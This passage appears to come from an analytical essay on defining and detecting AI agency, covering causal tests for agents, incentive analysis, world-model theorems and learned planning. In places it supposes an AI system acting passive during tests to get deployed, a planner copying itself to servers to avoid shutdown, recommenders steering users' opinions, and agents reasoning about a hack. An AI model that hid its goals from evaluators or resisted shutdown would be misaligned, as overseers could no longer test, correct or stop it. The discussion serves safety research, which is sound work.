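The mouse also needs a chance to notice the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the same three squares repeatedly and letting it adapt its policy based on earlier trials. A mechanism intervention is a change that lasts through all the trials, and the experimenter records the mouse's policy once it has settled.

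### Separating the goal from the means

The mouse changes its policy if either the ice or the cheese changes, so arrows run to its policy from both mechanisms. But the cheese is what it wants, and the ice matters only because it affects where the mouse ends up. To recover this difference, Kenton and colleagues cut some of the causal links and check which responses survive. An arrow from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V, is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

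- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else.
- The response disappears once the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything else.

In the mouse's case, getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. If the experimenter made the mouse's choice irrelevant, say by carrying the mouse to a random square, it would have no reason to keep adjusting its choice. Both conditions hold, so the arrow from the cheese mechanism is terminal. The arrow from the ice mechanism is not terminal, because the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the floor is if it gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up.

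The full procedure has four steps:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one, and draw an arrow if the other changes. Do this for object-level and mechanism variables alike.
2. Find the terminal arrows by applying the two conditions to each arrow between mechanisms.
3. If a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, label V a decision and W a utility, meaning something that the decision-maker values for its own sake.
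4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

In the mouse example, the procedure correctly labels the choice of direction as a decision, the cheese as a utility, and the mouse's position as neither. If three variables form a causal chain but none of their mechanisms respond to one another, there are no terminal arrows, so the procedure finds no agents.

The second condition excludes some behaviour that looks purposeful. A mouse with a fixed habit of running to whichever side has smelled of cheese most often will change direction when the cheese moves. It will also do so when the experimenter is going to carry it to a random square anyway, so the arrow is not terminal and the mouse's choice does not count as a decision. That seems right for a pure habit, but it may be too strict for a real agent with some habits, which might steer very effectively when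 its actions matter and behave the same way when they don't.

### What the correctness proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the true diagram of decisions, utilities and agents if five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, and the groups of different agents do not overlap.
2. Agents respond to every intervention with the policy that is best for them, given what the other agents do.
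3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Terminal arrows only ever run to the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it must infer from the human's behaviour, and both receive the same utility. The first assumption fails in this case, so the procedure wrongly treats the human and the robot as a single agent.

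The other failure matters more for safety, because the procedure misses an agent entirely. Suppose the first of two decision-makers can affect only the second's utility, while the second's choice affects both utilities. The first can still benefit from a policy that the second will respond to. A blackmailer is in roughly this position. Publishing the photographs earns the blackmailer nothing, but a policy of publishing them if the victim doesn't pay may earn a lot. Kenton and colleagues' assumptions rule out this way of gaining influence, and their procedure labels such a decision as ordinary chance. They leave open how to extend the procedure to agents that use their policies this way.

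The procedure has a weaker guarantee that needs fewer assumptions. It will label every real decision correctly, though it may also label other things as decisions, if four conditions hold. The model must include the agent's goal or a step towards it, and that goal or step must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. An available intervention must change the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to that intervention. For an evaluator worried about missing a dangerous agent, finding too many agents is better than finding too few.

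But each of these conditions can fail in practice. A capable system might have a reason to appear passive that the evaluator left out of the model, such as a preference for being deployed. It could then keep its policy unchanged during the experiment and adapt later. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), the summary of the journal version, accordingly presents the method as a way to find agents given a set of variables and under certain assumptions.

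### The thermostat and its designers

If someone modifies a heater to cool the room instead, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. The thermostat therefore fails the causal test, even though it normally behaves very much as if it wanted a certain temperature.

If its designers had known about the modified heater, however, they would have built a different thermostat. When we count the design process as part of the system, the thermostat's policy does respond to what the heater does, so the thermostat and its designers pass the test together. The designers would have passed without the thermostat, but Kenton and colleagues still think this insight is important, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They say the same of trained AI policies with frozen weights, which generally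 fail the test on their own but pass together with the training process.

Distinguishing a thermostat from its designers is useful for safety because a system that doesn't adapt will not look for another way to reach its target when people block the usual one. Swapping two wires is enough to defeat a thermostat. This supports the view that some non-agents are easier to control. But the test doesn't measure how much damage the original policy can do. An equally simple rule controlling a nuclear reactor's cooling pumps could cause a disaster without ever changing.

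### An incentive hidden between two parts

Kenton and colleagues used their method to correct two diagrams that could make a system look safer than it is. Both come from incentive analysis, in which researchers diagram a system's decisions and goals to work out what it has reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* as, roughly, an incentive to influence a variable as a means of gaining utility. If there is only one decision, such an incentive is possible only for variables on a causal path from the decision to the utility, so an analyst can check for it by looking at the diagram.

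One of the two corrections concerns actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each available action would bring. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximising Y, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so its utility is highest when its prediction is accurate.

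Neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its utility, yet the whole system pursues the reward. Suppose action *a* brings a reward of 1 and action *b* brings 5. A well-trained critic scores them 1 and 5, so the actor picks *b*. If someone swaps the rewards, the critic's prediction for *b* is too high by 4 and the critic's utility falls from 0 to −16. Once the critic learns the new rewards, its scores change and the actor switches to *a*. If the critic's scores were frozen, the actor would keep choosing *b*.

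Incentive analysis can imply that this system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, which is clearly wrong. This happens when the system is drawn with the critic as the only agent and the actor as machinery that follows advice, which seems a reasonable way to draw it. Within a single step, the critic's scores don't affect the action because the actor's policy is already in place, so neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this case privately in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

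The causal test identifies the actor as an agent too, because its policy responds to how the critic scores actions. The single-agent check therefore does not apply, and researchers would need one that captures what the actor and critic influence jointly. Kenton and colleagues also offer a coarser diagram that omits the critic and shows one agent pursuing the reward. The missing incentive reappears in this diagram.

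In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for the coarser diagram, and supply one. They count a simple model as a faithful version of a detailed one if corresponding interventions on the two models have matching results. They prove that the coarser diagram meets this standard, and that the combined system in it always chooses the best policy for the reward. So a system can pursue a goal that neither of its parts has, and checking the parts separately could miss that goal.

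Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out agency. Under certain technical conditions, if none of the parts in a group have mechanisms that respond to anything else in the system, the group is not an agent, except in the trivial sense that any behaviour maximises some utility function. More results of this kind would be valuable for safety, because a proof that there is no agent is much stronger evidence than a failure to find one.

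### An influence hidden in the data

The other correction concerns a system that recommends posts, where the analysts had labelled the agent correctly but left an influence on its goal out of their diagram. An algorithm that maximises clicks may have an incentive to push users towards more extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In their diagram, the user's later opinions no longer lie between the recommended posts and the utility, so the algorithm has no incentive to influence them.

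Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, ask where the user model comes from. Companies commonly build such models from records of past clicks, which already reflect the effects of earlier recommendations. Suppose angry posts make people angrier and more likely to click on the next angry post. The records would show the extra clicks, the model would learn to predict them, and the algorithm would recommend more angry posts. If angry posts didn't have this effect, the algorithm would recommend fewer of them.

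The algorithm's policy therefore depends on how its recommendations change people, so under the causal test the algorithm influences them in a goal-directed way. A mechanised graph shows this dependence as a path from how opinions change, to how the model predicts clicks, to the recommendation policy. The original diagram could not show the path because it had no mechanism variables. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis on an ordinary diagram is reliable only if no arrows run to the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

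Everitt and colleagues may have been right about the design they had in mind, which Kenton and colleagues think was probably a user model built in a different way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe this kind of model in more detail in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, and it does remove the incentive to change opinions.

Even so, this does not make the system safe. Farquhar and colleagues tested their approach in a simulation where recommenders earned a reward for each click and users who received good recommendations became more active. Under ordinary training, the recommender gradually increased predictable users' activity and made their tastes even more predictable. Removing the incentive to shift users' tastes slowed this drift but did not stop it, because preferences change faster when people see the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender keeps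 showing them what they like. A safety argument that covers only goal-directed influence would miss this remaining drift.

### Testing for one kind of influence

A mouse passes the causal test, so passing it is little reason for alarm. A system that passes steers towards something, but Carlsmith's argument requires far more, including planning and strategic awareness. The test is more useful for checking whether a system is trying to influence a particular variable that people want to protect, such as users' opinions.

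Human oversight is another such variable. Kenton and colleagues analyse a design in which a human can override an agent's decisions before they take effect. An agent that ignored how the human behaves would usually do worse, so the graph has an arrow from the override mechanism to the agent's policy. The arrow shows that the agent takes its overseer into account, but telling whether it cooperates with the overseer or tries to work around them would require looking at what the policy changes to.

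Systems also differ in how well they adapt. *Agency from a Causal Perspective* suggests measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, how many kinds of change in its environment it can handle, and how easily people can give it a new goal. It also borrows Dennett's scale of ways to adapt, which runs from evolution, through experience and planning, to learning from others. MacDermott and colleagues think language models probably belong at the top of this scale, because they learned a great deal from human writing and people can teach them through prompts.

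They also give a reason to hope that partial agents will be safer. Content recommenders and GPS navigation systems are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves. Evolution probably selected for goal-directedness and self-preservation together in animals, but AI systems don't have to face the same pressures. If developers can avoid creating systems that coherently try to preserve themselves, they might get most of the benefits of AI with much less danger. This argument is more specific than the claim that non-agents are safe, because it identifies which feature of agency the system would lack and why its absence should help.

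### Can anyone run the experiment?

Kenton summarised the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in a 2022 post also called *Discovering Agents*. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, objected that a physical system doesn't come divided into object-level variables and mechanisms, though he thought the definition works well once someone has made that division. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to identify them.

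Tom Everitt replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it gets its agency from evolution, as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer about the ant. He is interested in developing a notion of "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves. Humans would qualify, because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again.

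He pointed to an appendix that derives the division of variables from repetition. For example, a gambler plays two rounds on a row of slot machines, choosing a machine and getting a payout in each round. The gambler's policy for round two depends on what happened in round one, which depended on how the machines pay out. If we leave the events of round one out of the diagram, an arrow runs directly from the payout mechanism to the gambler's policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives a mechanised graph in which the gambler is an agent and the payout is the utility. To get this graph, the analyst only had to list the object-level variables.

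This is a good answer for systems that face the same situation many times, but it is less helpful for the situations that matter most in arguments about catastrophe. A chance to disable human oversight might come only once, so there would be no series of trials in which to watch the policy settle.

Roman Leventov raised a related problem in the LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*. The division assumes that a policy stays the same within a single trial, but a reflective agent may change its policy in response to one event, and other agents may account for this in their plans. The graph would then need an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, and the procedure returns an error when it finds such an arrow. One could reply that a rule for changing a policy is part of a broader policy, but then the modeller has to decide how much that broader policy includes.

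Leventov also argued that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, or observe it except through its effects, then it is a product of the modeller's imagination. He redrew the two corrected diagrams, and his version of the actor-critic system has only one agent, with the critic as part of the mechanism behind the actor's decision. This is close to the coarser diagram that Jørgensen and colleagues later justified, so the disagreement is probably smaller than it appears. Still, careful people can apply the same definition to the same algorithm and count a different number of agents.

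Another commenter asked how long the experiments would take. Kenton estimated that the time grows with the square of the number of variables, and suggested grouping variables together if this is too slow. That estimate counts the pairs of variables, but for each pair the basic procedure also has to try different settings of all the other variables. With twenty variables that can each take two values, ruling out a single arrow could require checking 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, settings of the other eighteen. Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient methods exist, and experiments are easy to run in software. The procedure also assumes that an agent immediately adopts its new best policy, whereas real systems take time to learn. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt co-supervised, studies how goal-directed behaviour emerges over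 time in systems with learning agents.

Everitt's main defence was that the work's value is conceptual, and that it is "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist. A commenter replied that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that he had put the point too strongly. He wrote that it matters that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this grounds our thinking even when nobody can run it in practice.

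The two corrected diagrams support him. Kenton and colleagues knew how the systems worked, so they could find both mistakes by working out what interventions would do, without needing to carry them out. An evaluator can't predict the result of an intervention as confidently for a large neural network whose workings nobody understands, and would have to try it.

Running this test is also much better at revealing agents than at ruling them out. A single intervention can be enough to show that a system adapts to the effects of its actions, but a system that didn't adapt in any of the tests might still have responded to an intervention that nobody tried. A developer who uses this test to call a system a non-agent should therefore report which effects of its actions they changed, whether the system could have noticed the changes, and whether an agent with the goals they are worried about would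 have had any reason to respond.

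## Fixed policies: systems that act without comparing alternatives

Some definitions of "agent" require the forecasting and choosing steps of the agent loop. Under these definitions, a system that goes straight from a situation to an action is not an agent, however good its actions are.

Dennett explains the distinction in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason magazine, using two terms from the AI researcher Gary Drescher. A *situation-action machine* is like someone who carries a list of rules in their wallet, looks up what to do for each important decision, and follows the rule without knowing the reason for it. A *choice machine* considers what would happen if it took each possible action, then picks one by how much it values the likely outcome.

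Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* describes a simulated creature with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The creature works out what would happen if it moved each way, then moves towards the fruit. Drescher counts this as a real choice even though the simulation is deterministic, because he sees choosing as a kind of computation, like adding up numbers. He expects designers and natural selection to favour choice machines like this one, since they achieve their goals better than creatures that act at random or see no point in acting. But a situation-action machine with the rule "move towards fruit" would also get the fruit.

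In *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts* (2009), Anna Salamon calls systems that choose by considering what they could do "could/should agents", and asks why anyone would build one instead of a look-up table. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a more demanding standard for goal-directed systems, which Kenton and colleagues summarise as self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (judging plans by their outcomes), scale (concern for large or distant effects), coherence and flexibility. A pure situation-action machine lacks at least planning and consequentialism.

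Applying these definitions requires looking inside the system, and it is not obvious what to look for. In the comments on Salamon's outline, one reader argued that even a planet embodies where it "could" go, since it follows laws that cover every possible position. Another replied that a planet does no computation that anyone could interpret as evaluating several choices. That seems right about planets, but a third reader knew of no way to make the judgement precise, and the judgement is much harder to make for a neural network with billions of weights.

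A fixed policy can still be a choice machine. For example, a chess program compares moves even if nobody ever updates its code. The planning definitions therefore exclude only fixed policies that don't compare options, whereas the causal test excludes fixed policies because they don't adapt.

### What the training process can tell an analyst

Kenton and colleagues generally count a fixed policy as an agent only together with the process that trained it, just as they count a thermostat only together with its designers. Suppose a company trains a policy to drive warehouse robots, installs it in ten thousand of them and switches off the training computers. On this account, the agent included the training process, which has ended, but the policy is still driving the robots.

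Considering the training process can help an analyst explain what the robots do. Suppose they often park in a doorway, which stops staff from coming in and interrupting them. The analyst could retrain the policy in a simulation where staff never interrupt. If the new robots no longer park there, training probably favoured the habit because it prevented interruptions. If they still do, the doorway may be a convenient place to wait.

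Retraining shows which effects shaped the policy, but not whether the finished policy can recognise a new way to produce them. It is therefore less useful for predicting what the existing robots will do if the staff start using another door. To find that out, the analyst has to open another door and watch. This matters because Carlsmith's argument depends on a deployed system that can notice when power would be useful.

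The answer also changes if the company keeps retraining the policy on records from the warehouses. The robots and the training process then form a system that can adapt, though slowly. If staff switch to another door this month, the retrained robots might park in front of that door next month.

### A table can copy a planner

To explain when could/should agents are worth building, Salamon imagines designing an agent called Joe to earn rewards on her behalf. She assumes that Joe's actions affect the world, that the actions he would have taken in other situations may also affect it, and that his internal wiring has no other effects. A planner and a hard-coded policy that respond the same way in every situation would then earn the same rewards.

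A fixed policy that reproduces a planner's behavior also does the same harm. Suppose a planner copies itself to other servers whenever engineers schedule it for shutdown, and someone records what it would do in every situation in a look-up table. A system that acts from the table makes no forecasts and compares no options, so it isn't an agent under any definition that requires planning, but it would be just as hard to shut down. The difference in how the two systems choose actions matters only if a situation arises that nobody recorded, or if computation itself has side effects, such as the heat Salamon mentions.

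So a situation-action machine can be dangerous in principle. In practice, nobody could build this one, because the table would be far too large.

### How large the table would be

Suppose a policy takes account of just 30 yes-or-no features of its situation, such as whether a door is open or a person is nearby. A table with a separate response for each combination needs

$$2^{30}=1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

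entries. Filling in one entry per second would take 34 years. Each further feature doubles the size, so 300 features would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A single photograph contains far more detail than 300 yes-or-no features can express.

A compact policy can reproduce only a tiny fraction of the possible tables. Even if each response is only "yes" or "no", 30 features allow 2 to the power of 1.07 billion tables, while a program one million bits long can take only 2 to the power of one million forms. A compact policy that succeeds in most of the billion situations must use some regularity in the task to handle many of them with the same computation.

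Salamon points out that a could/should agent playing chess can plan after seeing its opponent's move, so it can focus its computation on the current position, whereas a lookup table needs a response to every position in advance. She thinks these computational limits are part of the reason to build could/should agents.

But a compact policy need not plan. If the 30 features are thermometers that each show whether one spot in a building is cold, the rule "turn on the heating if at least 16 read cold" covers all 1.07 billion situations in one line. The size argument shows that a widely successful policy must compute something general, but for an easy task that computation can be very simple. To show that a policy contains detailed information about the world, we need to say more about the range of tasks it can handle.

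### Adapting to changes requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision with the aim of maximising a known utility. An experimenter changes the agent's environment in many ways, for instance by fixing a variable, shifting it or hiding it. The agent knows which change was made and responds with a policy. Its *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that changed environment.

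The theorem requires that some change in the environment would change the best policy, and that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. A doctor estimating a patient's risk can meet the second condition, since the estimate doesn't alter the disease, but a robot that moves boxes does not.

Levine illustrates the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treatment A cures 90 per cent of patients who have one strain of an infection and 20 per cent of those who have another, while treatment B cures half of each group. If a share α of the patients has the first strain, A's cure rate is

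$$0.9\alpha+0.2(1-\alpha)=0.2+0.7\alpha$$

This is higher than 0.5 when α is above 3/7, or about 0.43. An experimenter who gradually raises α will see a perfect agent switch from B to A at that point, which gives an equation that the cure rates must satisfy. Other experiments give more equations.

An imperfect agent might switch too early or too late. The regret from choosing the wrong treatment is 0.7 × |α − 3/7|, so an agent whose regret never exceeds 0.035 must switch within 0.05 of the right point, α = 3/7. If we allow twice the regret, the switch can be up to 0.1 away.

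Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. For almost all environments that meet the conditions, the policies of an agent with regret of at most δ under every such change determine an approximate causal model P′ of the environment, with

$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)|\le\gamma(\delta),\qquad \gamma(0)=0$$

Here P is the true probability that a variable takes the value v_i, given the values pa_i of its direct causes. The error limit γ(δ) grows linearly when δ is small. A perfect agent's policies exactly determine the causal model of everything that influences its utility, while an imperfect agent's policies may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to work out policies with low regret.

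This theorem concerns systems that would do very well on the causal test, since they respond competently to every change. It doesn't cover actions that affect the payoff by changing the world, which matter most in arguments about catastrophe. Richens and Everitt expected their proof could be extended to such actions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which is that extension.

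### Pursuing many goals requires a predictive model

A second theorem applies to policies that have never had to adapt to a changed environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider policies that take a goal as an input, such as a maintenance robot that people can send on different errands. The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, all of which the system can observe;
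- every state is reachable from every other, and the rules of the environment never change;
- the policy is deterministic and has at least two actions to choose from;
- for every goal that chains together up to n sub-goals, the policy's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

The goals can include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer", and we can infer from the policy's choice which alternative is more likely to succeed. For example, we could give a robot the goal that a sticky door opens either on at most k of its next 100 pushes or on more than k. If the robot's first move commits it to one of these outcomes, we can estimate how often the door opens from the value of k at which the robot's choice changes.

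Write P for the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ for the estimate that one can extract from the policy. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a small δ and a large n, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n. The formula gives the following limits:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Longest chain n | Largest possible error |
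|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

In the third row, the policy may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but its choices still determine the probability to within 0.1 because the goals are so long. In the last row, the error can be twice the probability. A capable policy may therefore contain almost no information about unlikely outcomes, which can include serious accidents.

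Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's last assumption. Even so, the extracted models were accurate on average, and their error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Another extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), deals with environments that a system can only partly observe.

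This result is stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as showing that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. The older theorem, as Richens and colleagues point out, allows a controller that does the same thing in every state, so a rock stuck in a drainpipe could count as a model of the water.

The new theorem has an exception that supports some hopes about non-agents. Richens and colleagues prove that when a policy only has to reach goals on the next step, it can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. Roughly, it only has to pick the action most likely to work, which doesn't require knowing how likely that is. A system that pursues only immediate results therefore need not contain a world model. It might still have one, but its competence wouldn't prove that it does.

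### A map in the signposts

Even if a world model can be recovered from a policy, the policy might not use that model for planning. For example, if every junction in a country had a signpost showing which road to take to any town, a patient visitor could reconstruct much of the road map from the signs. But no signpost compares routes, so if a bridge collapsed, the signs would still direct drivers towards it.

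Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the system uses it to plan. Levine similarly notes that the 2024 theorem leaves open how, or even whether, the system represents the model internally. The theorems therefore support one part of Carlsmith's argument more than the other. A policy that succeeds at long and varied tasks among people may well contain information about what power over them would achieve, but the theorems don't show whether it searches for ways to gain that power.

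Richens and colleagues suggest using the extracted model for safety, to check a system's behaviour in environments that its supervisors don't understand well. The model would become more accurate as the system became more capable, which is when supervisors would need it most. But they leave methods that scale to large systems for future work.

### Planning that nobody designed

Training can also produce a network that does search among options, even if its designers never wrote a search procedure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), the best-known account of this, defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself a search for networks that perform well, and it might find one that is also an optimiser.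 That network's objective could then differ from the one its designers trained it on.

Their case for expecting this resembles the argument from table size. If a task needs a complicated policy and training favours compact ones, then a search procedure plus an objective may be the shortest way to produce all the right responses. But searching takes time, and a network has only a limited number of steps to compute each output, which works against search.

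Planning inside trained networks was mostly theory in 2019, but there is now direct evidence of it. Richens and Everitt describe an early step towards that evidence, which came from a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the current board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predictions changed to match. This shows that the network uses the representation, but predicting legal moves doesn't require planning ahead.

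Bush and colleagues found something closer to planning in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied a network with no built-in planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. They could tell from the network's internal activity which way it was going to push the boxes many moves later, and could change its behaviour by altering these internal plans. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

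In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a smaller case in a language model. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated possible words to end it with. When the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. Carlsmith had left open whether text predictors plan internally while they write, and this model did plan, though only one line ahead.

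Language models also write out their plans. Levine reports that investigators of the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 relied on transcripts in which AI agents reasoned about how to carry it out. A model that writes down several options, considers what each would lead to and picks one is a choice machine in Drescher's sense, even if a fixed rule generates every word. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which makes them much harder to monitor.

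A developer cannot show that a system is a non-agent just by pointing out that nobody built a planner into it. Someone has to study the trained network. If the researchers don't know what form a plan would take, failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

### Learning without changing the weights

Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour either. Consider a gambler with two slot machines who follows one rule forever: play the same machine again after a win, and switch after a loss. If machine A pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine B 20 per cent, the gambler leaves A on a fifth of the rounds played there and leaves B on four fifths. In the long run, the share of rounds on A is

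$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2}=0.8$$

If someone swaps the payouts, the gambler soon plays B in 80 per cent of the rounds. The choices have adapted, although the rule is the same.

This gambler passes the causal test if "policy" means the behaviour that the system settles into over repeated trials, as in the mouse experiment, because that behaviour responds to the payouts. It fails if "policy" means the complete rule from past results to the next choice, because that rule never changes. Kenton and colleagues say only that trained policies fail the test "in general", which allows exceptions like this one.

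Language models are a much more capable exception. A model's *context window* is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, its own earlier outputs and the results of its actions. If a user tells a model in charge of a heater that the heater now cools the room, the model can stop switching it on when the room is cold. The model's weights stay the same, but it responds to the new effect of its action, which a thermostat cannot do.

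Richens and Everitt study this ability to adapt without retraining. They compare it to that of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to relearn medicine, and has to work out from existing knowledge how the treatment changes each diagnosis. In their mathematics, a description of the change is another input to the policy, so a policy with frozen weights can satisfy the theorem's conditions and adapt to every change the theorem covers.

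Freezing the weights still helps safety by making a system easier to study and reset. Evaluators can test the same network that people will use and restart it repeatedly from the same point. Whatever it learns from its context disappears when someone clears the context, unless a scaffold (ordinary software around the model) saves notes. But freezing the weights doesn't stop the system from finding another route to its goal within a session, and in a long session it may have plenty of time to do so.

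### Bundles of heuristics

One objection is that many trained policies may be bundles of heuristics that work in training and fail in unfamiliar situations. Levine cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a game character to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the end. Running right and avoiding obstacles would have been enough to succeed in training.

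A dangerous policy this brittle would, like the thermostat, be easier to control than a full agent. Gaining lasting power is a long task with many unfamiliar obstacles and opponents who change their methods. A policy that follows old habits would get stuck at some point, like the driver who trusts the signposts and reaches the collapsed bridge.

However, a policy that fails in one way can still be competent in others. The game character still jumped over obstacles on its way to the wrong place. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment failed completely at some goals, but their behaviour still contained a fairly accurate model of the environment. Heuristics can also make a system quite capable. Richens and colleagues note that people, too, handle new tasks with rules of thumb and comparisons to past cases.

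The objection also becomes weaker as systems improve. Under the conditions of the 2025 theorem, a policy must encode an accurate model of its environment to succeed at long and varied goals, so a bundle of narrow habits would fail at many of them. The real world doesn't meet those conditions exactly, but "it only has habits" describes the coin-chasing character much better than it describes a language model that completes software tasks lasting sixteen hours. Developers also work to remove this brittleness because customers want systems that cope with surprises, so a policy that got stuck at a blocked route last year may since have trained on thousands of them.

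## How the verdict changes with where the system's boundary is drawn

The same thermostat can pass or fail the causal test, depending on whether the analyst counts its designers as part of the system.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on choices the analyst makes beforehand, such as where to draw the system's boundary. They take a common definition with four requirements for an agent and try to show that each requirement depends on such a choice.

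An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world depending on how the person is using it. Similarly, in software, one can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or around only its last few layers, which makes the earlier layers part of the environment. Abel and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Nan Jiang that the choice of boundary can change which policy is optimal.

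An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this requirement, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Harder cases require a causal model, and the verdict depends on which variables the model includes.

The other two requirements are that the system has a goal and that it adapts its outputs to pursue it. Any behaviour fits some goal, as with the flickering lamp, so the analyst needs a rule for which goals count. The analyst also needs a rule for what counts as adaptation. A fixed policy that does one thing in rain and another in sunshine adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

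Abel and colleagues call these four choices a *reference frame*. In physics, for comparison, a seated train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the ground. Both statements are objectively true once we have picked a frame, but whether the train hits a car on a level crossing doesn't depend on the frame.

They call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, since some frames predict a system's behaviour much better than others. They themselves suggest that predictive power might be a good way to choose a frame. They also acknowledge that they have neither formally defined a frame nor formally proved their claim.

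Kenton and colleagues accept this limitation in their own procedure, which labels variables as decisions or utilities only relative to the other variables in the model. If an analyst studying the mouse on the ice leaves the cheese out of the diagram, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility, as if the mouse wanted to stand on a certain square for its own sake. If the analyst includes the cheese but leaves out the mouse's choice of direction, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues advise including only variables that the analyst knows how to measure and change. This rules out some bad diagrams, but two careful analysts could still include different variables.

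### A classifier that plays chess

One objection to Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed, is that a small addition can turn a non-agent into an agent. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only learns to label things correctly. But one could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality. Adding a line of code that plays the highest-graded move would then make the same network play chess.

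Suppose the network gives three legal moves a 62, 55 and 31 per cent chance of leading to a win. The classifier displays these numbers, and the player makes the move rated 62 per cent. Both use the same weights, but the player has an extra line of code that chooses a move based on the forecasts and makes it, which completes the agent loop. Under a definition that requires planning, the network and the line are an agent together, though neither is one alone. The network compares moves without choosing one, and the line picks the largest number it is given, whatever the numbers represent.

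The causal test gives a different result. If someone changes the line of code so that it plays the move with the lowest grade, a system that adapted in order to win would reverse its grades. This network grades the moves as before, and the program starts losing. Calling the network a classifier is therefore still informative, because it doesn't adjust its grades to get a result on the board, and anyone can stop it from winning by deleting one line. But if the developers had rewarded the network for winning instead of for accurate grades, retraining it with the changed line would reverse the grades, and the network and its training process together would pass the test.

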